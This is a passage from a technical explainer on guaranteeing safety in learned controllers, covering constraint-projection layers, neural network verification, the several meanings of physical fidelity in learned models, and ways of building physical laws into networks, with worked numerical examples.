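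*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure and proposes a repair. Its layer forms every group of constraints that is no larger than the number of outputs. For each group, it calculates an output that meets those constraints exactly, then discards the result if it violates any other constraint. It returns the remaining candidate closest to the network's original output. The compressors have three limits, which give three groups of one and three pairs, so there are six candidates. If each candidate is the nearest point for its group, only (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) satisfy all three limits, and the layer picks the first because it is closer to the original output, (7, 5). When a group's constraints don't fix a single output, as with the limit on the total alone, a second network learns to shift the candidate along the boundary.

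The drawback is the number of groups. With $m$ constraints and $n$ outputs, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\min(m,n)} \binom{m}{k} \le 2^m - 1.$$

One of the test problems had five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints and 1,023 groups. CAffNet satisfied every constraint and solved 1,000 such problems in 1.3 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for a conventional solver. HardNet took only 2 milliseconds but missed almost every equality by a small amount. Zhao, Lee and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more constraints than outputs, which violates HardNet's assumptions.

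*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a lighter version that keeps only the single constraints and the largest groups. In the test problem, this leaves 473 groups and cuts computation time by about 45%. For a fixed number of outputs, the number of groups now grows polynomially with the number of constraints, but the exponent is the number of outputs. For a problem the size of one of HardNet's tests, with 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, even the lighter version would have about $10^{40}$ groups. The method therefore suits a robot with a few motors much better than the dispatch of a large power grid.

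CAffNet can include actuator limits. In simulation, Zhao, Lee and colleagues gave a wheeled robot three obstacles, a bounded area and limits on its speed and turning rate. CAffNet violated none of the constraints, while HardNet and a penalised network each violated 2.6% of them and hit obstacles. CAffNet's cost was nearly twice HardNet's, partly because its robot went around obstacles rather than through them. When the researchers added the projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal, like the deadlocks that safety filters cause.

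In the lighter version, a network also sets the constant $\alpha$ in the barrier condition, which determines how early the controller has to intervene. The learned term must be zero at the edge of the safe set, so the network can make the controller intervene earlier or later inside the set without allowing the robot to leave it. The proof still requires the designers to supply a valid barrier function.

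### Sets with separate parts

All these constraints describe convex sets, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Many sets of safe actions are not convex. For example, a robot facing a pillar can safely steer left or right, but the average of the two leads straight into the pillar.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles sets made of several convex pieces with flat sides. A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the proposed output to each piece, and the layer projects the output onto the piece with the smallest estimate. The layer leaves an output unchanged if it is already inside a piece, and it never selects a piece that is empty for the current input. A badly trained classifier may therefore choose a poor piece, such as one that leads the long way round the pillar, but it cannot make the output unsafe.

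To keep a plant inside a safe set, the layer must allow only commands that keep the next state in that set. Chung and Kousik work backwards from the set to find every pair of state and command that leads into it, then fix the state at its current value to get the permitted commands. The method is exact when the plant's equations are piecewise linear, because the permitted commands then also form a collection of flat-sided pieces.

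Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a double integrator, a simulated mass whose acceleration the controller sets, like the car on a straight road. A network with only three hidden units had to imitate a given controller without leaving a non-convex region. Ordinary training reproduced the controller almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but the network often left the region. A method that repairs unsafe networks after training made the network safe but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the first training step and reached a loss of 0.3. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that they have applied it only to low-dimensional examples and that solving the projection slows the network in operation.

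ShardNet takes its projection step from HardNet-Cvx, the version of HardNet that handles general convex sets by calling a numerical solver. Min and colleagues classify HardNet-Cvx's guarantee as asymptotic, meaning the output approaches the permitted set as the solver runs. Designers should therefore leave a margin at least as large as the solver's tolerance.

### Approaching the permitted set by iteration

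Some methods handle a wider range of constraints but correct violations gradually. In *DC3* (2021), by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, the network outputs only some of the variables, a completion step calculates the rest from the equality constraints, and a correction step then reduces any violations of the inequality constraints.

Suppose the two compressors must deliver exactly 10 kilowatts, and the first may use at most 6.5. If the network outputs 7 for the first, completion sets the second to 3. If each correction then halves the excess, the first compressor's setting falls from 7 to 6.75, then to 6.625, and completion raises the second to keep the total at 10. After ten corrections, the excess is about half a watt, which may be too small to matter, though it never reaches zero.

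DC3's result depends on the number and size of its corrections. On the problem with 100 outputs, Min and colleagues first found that DC3 violated about two of the 50 inequalities on average. In their revised paper, it violated none, but its solutions were worse than HardNet's and training took almost three times as long. This difference suggests that DC3's compliance has to be rechecked for each application.

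*FSNet* (2025), by Nguyen and Donti, starts from the network's complete output and runs an optimiser that minimises a measure of the total constraint violation. Nguyen and Donti prove feasibility and convergence under certain conditions, one of which is roughly that the slope of this measure is not zero while any violation remains. They report negligible violations, even on problems that do not meet these conditions, and say that extremely large problems remain open. Zhao, Lee and colleagues object that exact feasibility still depends on running enough iterations and on the chosen tolerance. This objection is stronger for a controller that has a few milliseconds to compute each command than for a planner that has minutes.

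### When no permitted output exists

The guarantees of HardNet, CAffNet and ShardNet assume that at least one permitted output exists for every input. DC3 and FSNet also need one for their corrections to succeed. The assumption fails for the car that is already too close to stop in time, where the barrier condition required braking of 10 m/s² but the brakes could deliver only 8 m/s².

The layers respond differently. If the network requests 9 m/s², HardNet's formula adds 1 for the lower limit, subtracts 1 for the upper limit and returns 9, which satisfies neither, without flagging an error. CAffNet rejects every candidate and has no output to return. ShardNet gives every piece the score reserved for empty sets, so software can detect the problem immediately. Chung and Kousik recommend pairing the layer with a backup controller for such cases.

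A projection layer therefore still needs a control-invariant set. If the barrier function is valid under the actuator limits and the car starts inside the safe set, the layer always has a feasible output to return. If the designers ignored the actuator limits, it may have none when braking is most urgent.

### Hard constraints compared with penalties

*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) showed that hard constraints were computationally feasible, but they worked no better than penalties and did not produce the benefits expected in theory. The paper presented constraints mainly as a way to improve predictions and reduce the need for labelled data.

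Later experiments answer part of this. Min and colleagues trained networks on 50 points from the middle of a curve, between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2. HardNet's typical error was 0.40, compared with 1.06 for a plain network and 1.45 for a penalised one, which also broke the constraints by up to 3.4 on average. The constraints gave HardNet information about regions without data, where the penalty had no training points to act on. Hard constraints clearly improved accuracy under distribution shift here, though the problem was small and artificial and its constraints were very informative.

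Zhao, Lee and colleagues report a similar advantage for a version of CAffNet, which had 73% less error than a penalised network. This is weak support, because the penalised network's results varied by more than that difference across five training runs.

The obstacle experiment partly agrees with the 2017 result, since the penalised network had a lower cost than HardNet. Penalties may still be the better choice if only cost matters and small violations are acceptable. The stronger reason to use a projection layer is that its constraint holds even at inputs not seen in training. The developers of the new methods also ran these comparisons themselves, and HardNet did much worse when Zhao, Lee and colleagues tested it on problems they chose.

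### Verification after training

Verification checks whether a trained network can produce a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. If a solver proves that no such input exists, the network satisfies the constraint over the whole range. Otherwise, the solver may return a counterexample, a specific input for which the network violates the constraint.

Most verifiers work with networks built from ReLU units. Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once the case that applies to each unit is known, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. Verification is difficult because a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

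Good solvers examine only a tiny fraction of these. Take a network with two units that turns a sensor reading $x$ between 0 and 1 into a command

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + 1) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

and suppose the command must never exceed 1.6. The first unit's input is always positive, so it needs no case split. The second unit changes at $x = 0.5$. Below that point $y = x + 1$, and above it $y = 2 - x$. Both are at most 1.5, which proves the property with two cases instead of four.

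A method that needs less computation bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.6. Min and Azizan describe the same trade-off in general. Exact verifiers can always determine whether a network is safe, but they have not scaled to practical networks. Approximate verifiers never certify an unsafe network, but they often fail to certify a safe one.

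#### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied exact verification to the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks score each of five instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score.

One property they checked requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. In the version Min and colleagues used, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, at a bearing of 0.2 to 0.4 radians, and neither aircraft flies faster than 400 feet per second. Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft.

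Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It treats the network and the forbidden output as one system of equations and inequalities and looks for a solution. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and often it doesn't have to. Tight bounds on each unit's input remove further splits, as they did for the first unit in the small example.

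The solver verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues report that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could. But these properties concern one instruction at a time. Bak and Tran later showed that two aircraft can still collide after a sequence of instructions from the same family of networks.

#### Current tools and network sizes

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,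 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' scalability and speed. Shared tests like these make developers' claims about speed much easier to trust, but they do not show that a network is safe in a control loop unless the specification also describes the plant.

Closed-loop proofs still involve much smaller networks. Chung and Kousik verified a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, for the double integrator. Its output is a number for each pair of state and command, and a value of zero or less marks the pair as safe. The proof has to establish two facts:

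1. Every pair that the network marks as safe satisfies the safety limit.
2. After every such pair, the next state has another command that the network marks as safe.

The second fact is harder to prove because the solver has to find a suitable command for every state. Chung and Kousik train another network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to suggest that command. The solver then searches for a state at which the suggestion fails. This search covers the first network twice, before and after the step, and the second network once, with 192 ReLU units in total. If it finds no failure, the proof is complete. If it finds one, the first network may be wrong or the suggestion may be poor, so they check directly whether a better command exists. Earlier work had treated every such failure as an error in the first network. With the extra check, the verified safe set was three times larger.

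The plant in this proof has only two state variables, and Chung and Kousik concede that their techniques scale poorly to systems with more. They also warn that correcting the network at one counterexample can make it unsafe somewhere else, so repeated repairs may never produce a safe network. Bak and Tran's closed-loop analysis covered 45 networks, but only in a simplified setting.

### Choosing between the two routes

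| | Projection layer | Verification after training |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Every output satisfies the built-in constraint | One trained network has a stated property |
| Inputs covered | Every input with a permitted output | Every input in the stated range |
| Network size | Does not affect the proof | Main obstacle to the proof |
| Main cost | Extra computation for every command | Long computation before use, with no certain result |
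| After retraining | Proof still holds | Engineers must repeat the proof |

The layer's greatest advantage is that the network before it can be arbitrarily large, because the guarantee depends only on the last calculation. Zhao, Lee and colleagues attach their layer to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Verification, by contrast, adds no computing time to each command. It can also cover properties that are hard to build into a layer, which is why Chung and Kousik use it to check that a safe command always leads to another safe command.

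Min and colleagues tested the layer on the Horizontal Collision Avoidance System, a problem closely related to ACAS Xu. They used the five properties from the Reluplex work that they could write as convex constraints, a total of 17 inequalities. The layer eliminated all violations with no clear loss of accuracy. But computation time rose about 7,000-fold, from 1.3 microseconds to 9.4 milliseconds, because the layer had to call a numerical solver. Projection also places a corrected output on the boundary of the permitted set, where two instructions can have equal scores. Designers would need to add a small margin to ensure that the required instruction has the lowest score.

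The two methods can also work together. In their last experiment, Chung and Kousik used ShardNet to enforce the safe set of a learned network, simulating ten steps from each of 3,000 starting states. Every run stayed safe when the network had been verified, but about 20 runs broke the safety limit when it had not, because ShardNet was correctly enforcing a set that was not safe.

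## What physical fidelity means

Safety filters, projection layers and closed-loop proofs rely on a model of the plant, so engineers have to judge whether the model's physical fidelity is good enough. Researchers use "physical fidelity" for several properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four meanings

The most common measure is prediction error on test data. Engineers hold back some recordings from training, give the model each recorded state $x_i$ and command $u_i$, and compare its prediction with the state $x_i^+$ that actually followed:

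$$E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat f(x_i,u_i) - x_i^{+}\big\rVert.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the learned model and $M$ is the number of test examples. $E$ is an average that usually covers a single step, and it contains no information about states missing from the recordings.

Physical consistency means agreement with known physical laws. Engineers list the laws to check and, for each law $j$, define a residual $Q_j$ that is zero for any model that obeys the law. A model $\hat f$ is consistent if $Q_j[\hat f] = 0$ for every law on the list, so the result depends on which laws the engineers include. For a frictionless pendulum, one residual is the energy after a step minus the energy before it.

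Dynamical fidelity is how closely a model matches the way the real system evolves and responds. If the plant changes at rate $\dot x = F(x)$ and the model at rate $\hat F(x)$, perfect fidelity means that $\hat F = F$ at every state. In a controlled plant, both rates also depend on the command, so the model must respond correctly to commands too. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, point out that a complete test is usually impossible. Scientists instead compare particular processes, such as wave speed or the response to a push.

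Adequacy for a decision concerns only what the model is for. Let $C(u)$ be the real cost of decision $u$, and let $\hat u$ be the decision that looks best according to the model. The model is adequate, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$C(\hat u) - \min_u C(u) \le \varepsilon$$

in every situation that its intended use covers, and if $\hat u$ also respects the safety limits on the real plant. The minimum is over decisions that respect those limits. Errors that leave the choice unchanged do not count. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, come close to this definition for simulators that evaluate robots. They require the simulator to preserve "decision-relevant properties", meaning the ranking of the robot's controllers, the prediction of success and the risk profile.

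The meaning of "fidelity" varies widely between papers. *Structure-preserving fidelity diagnostics for partial differential equations* (Flouris, 2026) uses "fidelity diagnostics" for tests of what Lassen and colleagues call physical consistency. In *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (Cook, 2026), a "high-fidelity model" is the slow, complete simulation that a faster model imitates, whether or not that simulation matches nature. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) calls video models "higher-fidelity" than physics-based simulators, partly because they can represent deformable objects. A claim of high fidelity is therefore hard to interpret unless its author explains what the model was compared with and in which respect.

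### Three wrong oscillators

A weight on a frictionless spring is simple enough to show how one of these properties can hold without another. In suitable units, its state is a position $q$ and a momentum $p$, which change at rates $p$ and $-q$. The energy $\tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$ is constant, so the state moves around a circle and returns to its starting point after time $2\pi$.

Suppose a learned model runs the true equations 5% too fast. Its state stays on exactly the right circle and conserves energy perfectly. Lassen and colleagues calculate its distance from the true state after time $\tau$, for a circle of radius 1 and a model that runs $\lambda$ times too fast:

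$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert = 2\left|\sin\frac{(\lambda-1)\tau}{2}\right|.$$

This reaches its maximum of 2 when $\tau = \pi/|\lambda - 1|$. For $\lambda = 1.05$, that is 62.8, or ten cycles. By then the model has completed ten and a half cycles and places the weight on the opposite side of the circle.

Their second model has perfect timing but slight damping, so the swing shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\gamma\tau}$. A third model could have the right timing but gain 0.1% in energy at every step. The table compares all three, with 100 steps per cycle and $\gamma = 0.01$.

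| Model | Error after one step | After ten cycles (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too fast | 0.3% of the amplitude | Correct energy, half a cycle ahead |
| Slightly damped | 0.06% | Correct timing, 28% of the energy |
| Energy grows 0.1% per step | 0.05% | Correct timing, 2.7 times the energy |

The model with the smallest one-step error gains 0.1% in energy at each step, so after 1000 steps its energy has grown by a factor of $1.001^{1000} \approx 2.7$. Amplitude grows with the square root of the energy, so the swing ends 65% too wide. This model would fail an energy test but pass a test of the period, and the fast model would do the opposite.

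Which model is adequate depends on the question. The fast model correctly predicts that the weight will never hit a stop 20% beyond its normal swing, while the model that gains energy wrongly predicts that it will. But an engineer who needs to catch the weight on its tenth swing should not use the fast model.

The energy test misses the speed error because conservation of energy determines the circle but not how fast the state moves around it. Lassen and colleagues show that in a system with $n$ state variables, even $n-1$ independent conserved quantities do not determine the speed along the path. Each additional law can shrink the set of models that pass, but some of those left may still behave very differently from the plant. A complete list of laws would single out the true dynamics, but engineers rarely have one.

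A stricter test, which Lassen and colleagues call a budget, compares the change in some quantity over an interval with the change that the true equations would produce from the states the model visits. It detects the error in the fast model, whose position changes 5% too much. But the test requires the true equations, which engineers may not have. It can also miss errors that cancel, such as a flow that is too fast in the first half of the interval and too slow in the second.

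This limitation matters in control because many errors there are wrong parameters rather than violations of physical laws. The braking proof assumed that $b$ was 10 m/s², but on the wet road it was 7. A model with the wrong $b$ still obeys Newton's laws, so no check of physical consistency would have found the error.

### Forecast error and atmospheric dynamics

The fast oscillator is a counterexample that proves physical consistency does not imply dynamical fidelity. Lassen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which addresses the separate question of whether low forecast error implies dynamical fidelity.

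The researchers used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, as the reference. From 46 winters, they picked 772 starting times when an index of the circulation around the Arctic was close to zero. They then searched for earlier conditions, such as wave activity in the upper atmosphere, that predicted how the index would move over the next ten days. They discarded patterns that did not hold up across winters and tested whether three neural weather models reproduced the remaining 672. The table gives average errors for days 6 to 10.

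| Model | Temperature error (degrees) | Error in the mean index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 | 0.09 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 | 0.17 |

FengWu had the lowest temperature and wind errors throughout the forecast. Of the three models, it also reproduced the patterns best for the first three days, but worst by day 10. The ranking also varied with the type of event. GraphCast was closer than FengWu when the index fell strongly but less close when it fell weakly, so a single fidelity score would have hidden the difference.

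This is fair evidence that the two measures can disagree, but some of the patterns depend on up to 30 days of earlier weather that the models never receive, so part of the disagreement may come from missing inputs rather than wrong dynamics. The patterns are also predictive rather than causal, and nobody has yet shown that they hold outside this dataset.

### When the test data share the model's error

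Engineers often train a model on simulated data and then test it on more data from the same simulator. Flouris shows that this can hide a serious error. A numerical solver solves what is called the modified equation, which differs slightly from the intended one. A model that fits the solver's output well learns the modified equation too, so test data from the same solver don't reveal the error.

The oscillator that gains energy is a realistic example because explicit Euler, the simplest simulation method, multiplies its energy by $1 + h^2$ at each step of length $h$. With 200 steps per cycle, the energy grows by almost exactly 0.1% per step. A network that learned this growth from the simulator's output would appear accurate on its test data.

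Flouris trained otherwise identical models on data from different solvers for five systems (two oscillators and three standard equations for fluids and waves), then compared each model with an accurate solution of the true equation. For the Burgers equation, which describes a simple viscous flow, three models had test losses within a factor of 1.7 of one another, but their errors against the accurate solution differed by a factor of 71. The model with the largest error was trained on data from a solver that adds artificial viscosity for numerical stability, and the model's viscosity was 41% too high.

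The proposed remedy is a set of diagnostics that do not need the training data and usually do not need the governing equation. Each measures how much the trained model violates a single known property, such as energy conservation or a symmetry, relative to the size of the terms involved. Flouris compared the largest diagnostic with the true error by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

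| Systems | Diagnostic and true error | Test loss and true error |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, Korteweg–de Vries and both oscillators | 0.71 to 0.94 | −0.70 to +0.13 across all five systems |
| Two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow | −0.62 | (included above) |

In the Navier–Stokes case, the model with the best conservation properties had the third-lowest true error of the four models. The diagnostics identified the solver with the right structure but were misleading about which model would predict the flow best.

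Each diagnostic also misses some errors. A test of whether the physics looks the same to a moving observer gave almost identical scores with and without the artificial viscosity. Checking conservation of mass could not distinguish the solvers either, because they all conserve mass. Another common check compares two short steps with one long step. In an exact calculation for a rotating system, a model with dynamics 12% wrong passed this check with an error of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, because its dynamics were self-consistent even though they described a different system.

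The results are strong evidence against relying on test loss when the training and test data come from the same source, but weaker evidence for the diagnostics. These measure violations of structural properties. Numerical solvers tend to violate such properties in proportion to their error, but a model with a wrong friction coefficient may violate none of them. The models were also simple formulas rather than deep networks, and Flouris compared at most five solvers per system.

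### Mass conservation in blood flow

A network can also appear to have learned a law when it has only copied a pattern in its data. In *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) trained networks to predict blood velocity in the aorta, the body's main artery. Blood barely compresses, so the flow into any small volume must equal the flow out, and the divergence, which measures any imbalance, should be zero.

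On simulated flow in five patients' aortas that were not used in training, one version of the network produced an average normalised divergence of 0.0027, close to the reference simulation's 0.0021. Cieślak and Czyżewski then repeated the experiment on a synthetic benchmark of pulsating flow in straight tubes, which has an exact solution. They report that the predicted divergence there was about 100 times that of the true field, though their rounded figures of 0.1 and 0.0001 suggest a ratio nearer 1,000. Even a network that received the correct velocity as an input had this problem.

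They conclude that the good result on patients came from the training data and not from a learned law. That is plausible, since nothing in the training enforced conservation, but the experiment did not test the same trained network in both settings. They retrained the network for the synthetic benchmark on only 24 cases, and it overestimated speeds by a factor of three to five. In their check of the measuring method, random velocity errors of 10% produced a divergence of 0.12 in a field that conserves mass. The synthetic result could therefore reflect general inaccuracy. Either way, low divergence on familiar cases does not assure an engineer that a network will conserve mass on new ones, unless its design enforces conservation.

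The study also identifies errors that training cannot remove. The shape of an artery determines the line along which blood flows, but not which way it flows or how fast. Networks that received only the shape predicted the reverse direction at 16% of the high-energy points in patients and 33% in the synthetic tubes. Supplying the direction eliminated these reversals. A model cannot be faithful to a plant if its inputs omit something that determines the plant's behaviour, such as the slope missing from a driver's recordings.

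### World models for robots

In robotics, a world model is a learned simulator, usually one that generates video. It receives a camera image and the robot's intended actions, and predicts the images that would follow. Developers can feed those images back to the robot's controller, which chooses the next action, and repeat this to simulate a whole task without a physical robot. This appeals to developers because real trials take a lot of labor. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work.

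A convincing video is of little use here if the predicted result does not depend on the robot's actions. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world model configurations for this fault. It altered successful action sequences so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing an object early or overshooting it. A faithful model should then predict the failure. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

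| World model | Completes the task under correct actions | Predicts failure under faulty actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after further training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 35.9 |

The DreamDojo models receive motor commands, while the versions of Wan and Kling in the table receive written instructions, which may make a failure easier to recognise. The further training used recordings from a humanoid robot, mostly of successful tasks. It greatly improved predictions of success, but the smaller model became worse at predicting failure and the larger one got no better at it.

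Yang and colleagues call this fault optimism bias, and their explanation is convincing. Robot datasets consist mainly of successes, so a model can predict most recordings well by continuing each scene towards success and making little use of the actions. Such a model would also score well on a test set with the same proportion of successes.

Their scores come from automated judges, which agreed with human experts in more than 85% of cases. Most of the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between 92% and 12.8% is far too large to attribute to the small sample.

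A simulator with an optimism bias can rank controllers correctly and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose controller A succeeds in 50% of real attempts and controller B in 80%. A simulator that reproduces every success but turns 87% of failures into successes would give them success rates of about 94% and 97%. B still ranks first, but a developer who requires a 90% success rate would wrongly approve both.

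For this reason, correlation with real results, the usual test of these simulators, is not enough by itself. *OSCAR* (2026) compared a world model's scores with real results for seven robot controllers. One variant had a rank correlation of 0.64, which could easily arise by chance with so few controllers, although the paper reports a stronger correlation for its preferred variant. *DreamTrue* (2026) also measured the error in the predicted success rate. Its baseline showed failed grasps as successes, and further training on counterfactual cases reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The rank correlation was 0.94, but the comparison was with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

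Ma and colleagues provide the largest comparison, with 2,989 paired trajectories, eight tasks and seven world models. They score outcome above appearance, so a prediction with the right outcome but unrealistic physics gets 2 out of 3, while a stable, realistic video with the wrong outcome gets 1. They find that a simulator's reliability depends mainly on whether it follows the robot's actions over long periods, and much less on short-term visual realism. They also use the benchmark to promote their own model, which calls for some caution. However, Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about appearance, and *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) reports that training a model to respond more faithfully to actions improved its agreement with real success rates.

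### How much fidelity is enough

One view, also held in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model needs to be right only where a decision depends on it. No model is right everywhere, and effort spent on irrelevant detail is wasted. The blood-flow study contains an extreme example. In simulated U-shaped tubes, a network given only the tube's shape predicted the pressure drop better than one also given the true velocity, although the first network's flow directions were 11 times less accurate. Cieślak and Czyżewski take this as a warning against relying on a single summary figure, but an engineer who only has to choose a pump for similar tubes could reasonably prefer the first network.

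The opposing view is that a model should be faithful in general, because nobody knows all its future uses. Suppose a model gives a car's maximum deceleration as 7 m/s² when the real value is 10 m/s². The error is harmless if the controller uses the model to decide when to brake for an obstacle, because the car stops from 20 m/s in 20 metres instead of the predicted 28.6. But if engineers later reuse the model to check whether a lorry behind has enough room to stop, the error is dangerous, because the car will stop in 8.6 metres less than predicted.

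A stronger reason for general fidelity is that the relevant states can change even when the use does not. An optimiser searches for commands that the model rates highly, including some that it overrates. A robot trained in a world model where weak grips wrongly succeed could learn to grip too weakly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Engineers therefore cannot decide before training which states matter and ignore the rest.

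No finite set of tests can establish general fidelity, so it is not a workable requirement. Adequacy is a better standard for a model with a fixed purpose, but only if engineers specify the states, commands and length of time the model must cover, and test it across that whole range. The tests should include commands that ought to fail. A simulator for training new controllers needs dynamical fidelity over a much wider range, because training will steer controllers toward its weak points. Engineers should retest the simulator with each controller trained in it. If a safety proof depends on the model, engineers need a bound on its largest error, because even a good average over the right range is insufficient.

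## Building physical laws into a learned model

Engineers often know some of the laws a plant obeys, such as conservation of mass, even when they have no complete model of it. They can use a known law in three ways: penalise a network's violations during training, correct its outputs afterwards, or design it so that it cannot break the law. A tank that receives 10 litres of water a minute illustrates the difference. Whatever does not flow out stays in the tank, so the outflow and the storage rate must sum to 10 litres a minute.

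### Penalties on the residual

Physics-informed training adds the law to the quantity that training minimises. If the law has the form $F(x, y) = 0$ for input $x$ and state $y$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert \hat y(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert F(x_j, \hat y(x_j))\rVert^2.$$

The first sum measures the fit to $M$ recorded examples. The second measures the residual at $K$ points, which need no recorded answers, so engineers can place them where data are scarce. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

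Training then produces a compromise between fitting the data and satisfying the physical law. Suppose faulty meters recorded an outflow of 7 and a storage rate of 4 for the tank, a total of 11. Minimizing the loss on this example alone leaves an imbalance of $1/(1 + 2\lambda)$, which is 0.33 litres a minute for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.05 for $\lambda = 10$. Because the penalty is squared, no finite weight removes the imbalance completely.

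Afonso, Viegas and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Denoising Model as a Physical Surrogate Model*, point out two practical obstacles. The data term and the penalty can pull the weights in conflicting directions, and many simulators return only a finished solution, so $F$ is not available in differentiable form for training.

### Exact corrections

A correction leaves the network alone and adjusts its output. For a balance of the form $a^\top y = b$, the projection layer described earlier becomes

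$$y' = \hat y - \frac{a^\top \hat y - b}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

For the tank, $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = 10$. If the network predicts an outflow of 7 and a storage rate of 4, the excess is 1, and the formula subtracts 0.5 from each. The corrected values, 6.5 and 3.5, sum to exactly 10.

The balance alone cannot show which prediction was wrong. Each of the table's three rows gives a pair of true values that is possible with an inflow of 10, and the correction returns the same answer for every row.

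| True outflow and storage | Errors before correction | Errors after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | Outflow 1 too high | Outflow 0.5 too high, storage 0.5 too low |
| 7 and 3 | Storage 1 too high | Outflow 0.5 too low, storage 0.5 too high |
| 3 and 7 | Outflow 4 too high, storage 3 too low | Outflow 3.5 too high, storage 3.5 too low |

In the first row, the correction makes a correct storage prediction wrong, and the tank fills faster than the corrected model predicts. The correction never increases the combined (root-sum-square) error as long as the true values satisfy the balance, but in the last row the error barely shrinks. If the inflow meter is wrong and the real inflow is 11, the original prediction may have been perfect.

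Engineers can improve the correction if they know which prediction is less reliable. If outflow errors are typically three times as large as storage errors, and the two are independent, the best correction subtracts 0.9 from the outflow and 0.1 from the storage. Engineers have to get the relative error sizes from a source other than the balance.

### Energy-based architectures

In the third approach, the law holds whatever weights training produces. The best-known example is a network that predicts a single number, the potential energy $E$, from the positions $r$ of a set of particles. Software then differentiates the network to get the forces:

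$$F = -\nabla E(r).$$

The total energy, kinetic plus potential, changes at the rate $v \cdot (F + \nabla E)$, where $v$ is the velocity, $F$ is the force and $E$ is the learned potential energy. If the model computes the force as $F = -\nabla E$, this rate is zero for every $E$, including a badly trained one. If a network instead predicts forces directly and they differ from $-\nabla E$ by an error $e$, the total energy changes at the rate $v \cdot e$, so the simulation can gain or lose energy at every step.

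Most controlled plants have friction and receive energy from outside. A car's brakes turn motion into heat, for example, so a model that conserved mechanical energy would predict a car that never slows. Drgoňa and colleagues describe an architecture for such plants, the port-Hamiltonian network:

$$\dot x = (J - R)\,\nabla H(x) + G u, \qquad J = S - S^\top, \qquad R = LL^\top.$$

Networks output the stored energy $H$ and the matrices $S$, $L$ and $G$. The matrix $J$ can only move energy between parts of the plant, $R$ can only remove it, and the command $u$ acts through $G$. The stored energy therefore never rises faster than the input supplies energy.

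### The test in molecular simulation

Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms forward by about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) and repeating. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so a network trained on their results often replaces them. These simulations are a good test of built-in laws because an isolated group of atoms conserves energy exactly and each prediction feeds into the next, as in a control loop. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) also observe in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that the governing equation is fully known, unlike in most machine learning.

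#### Energy drift

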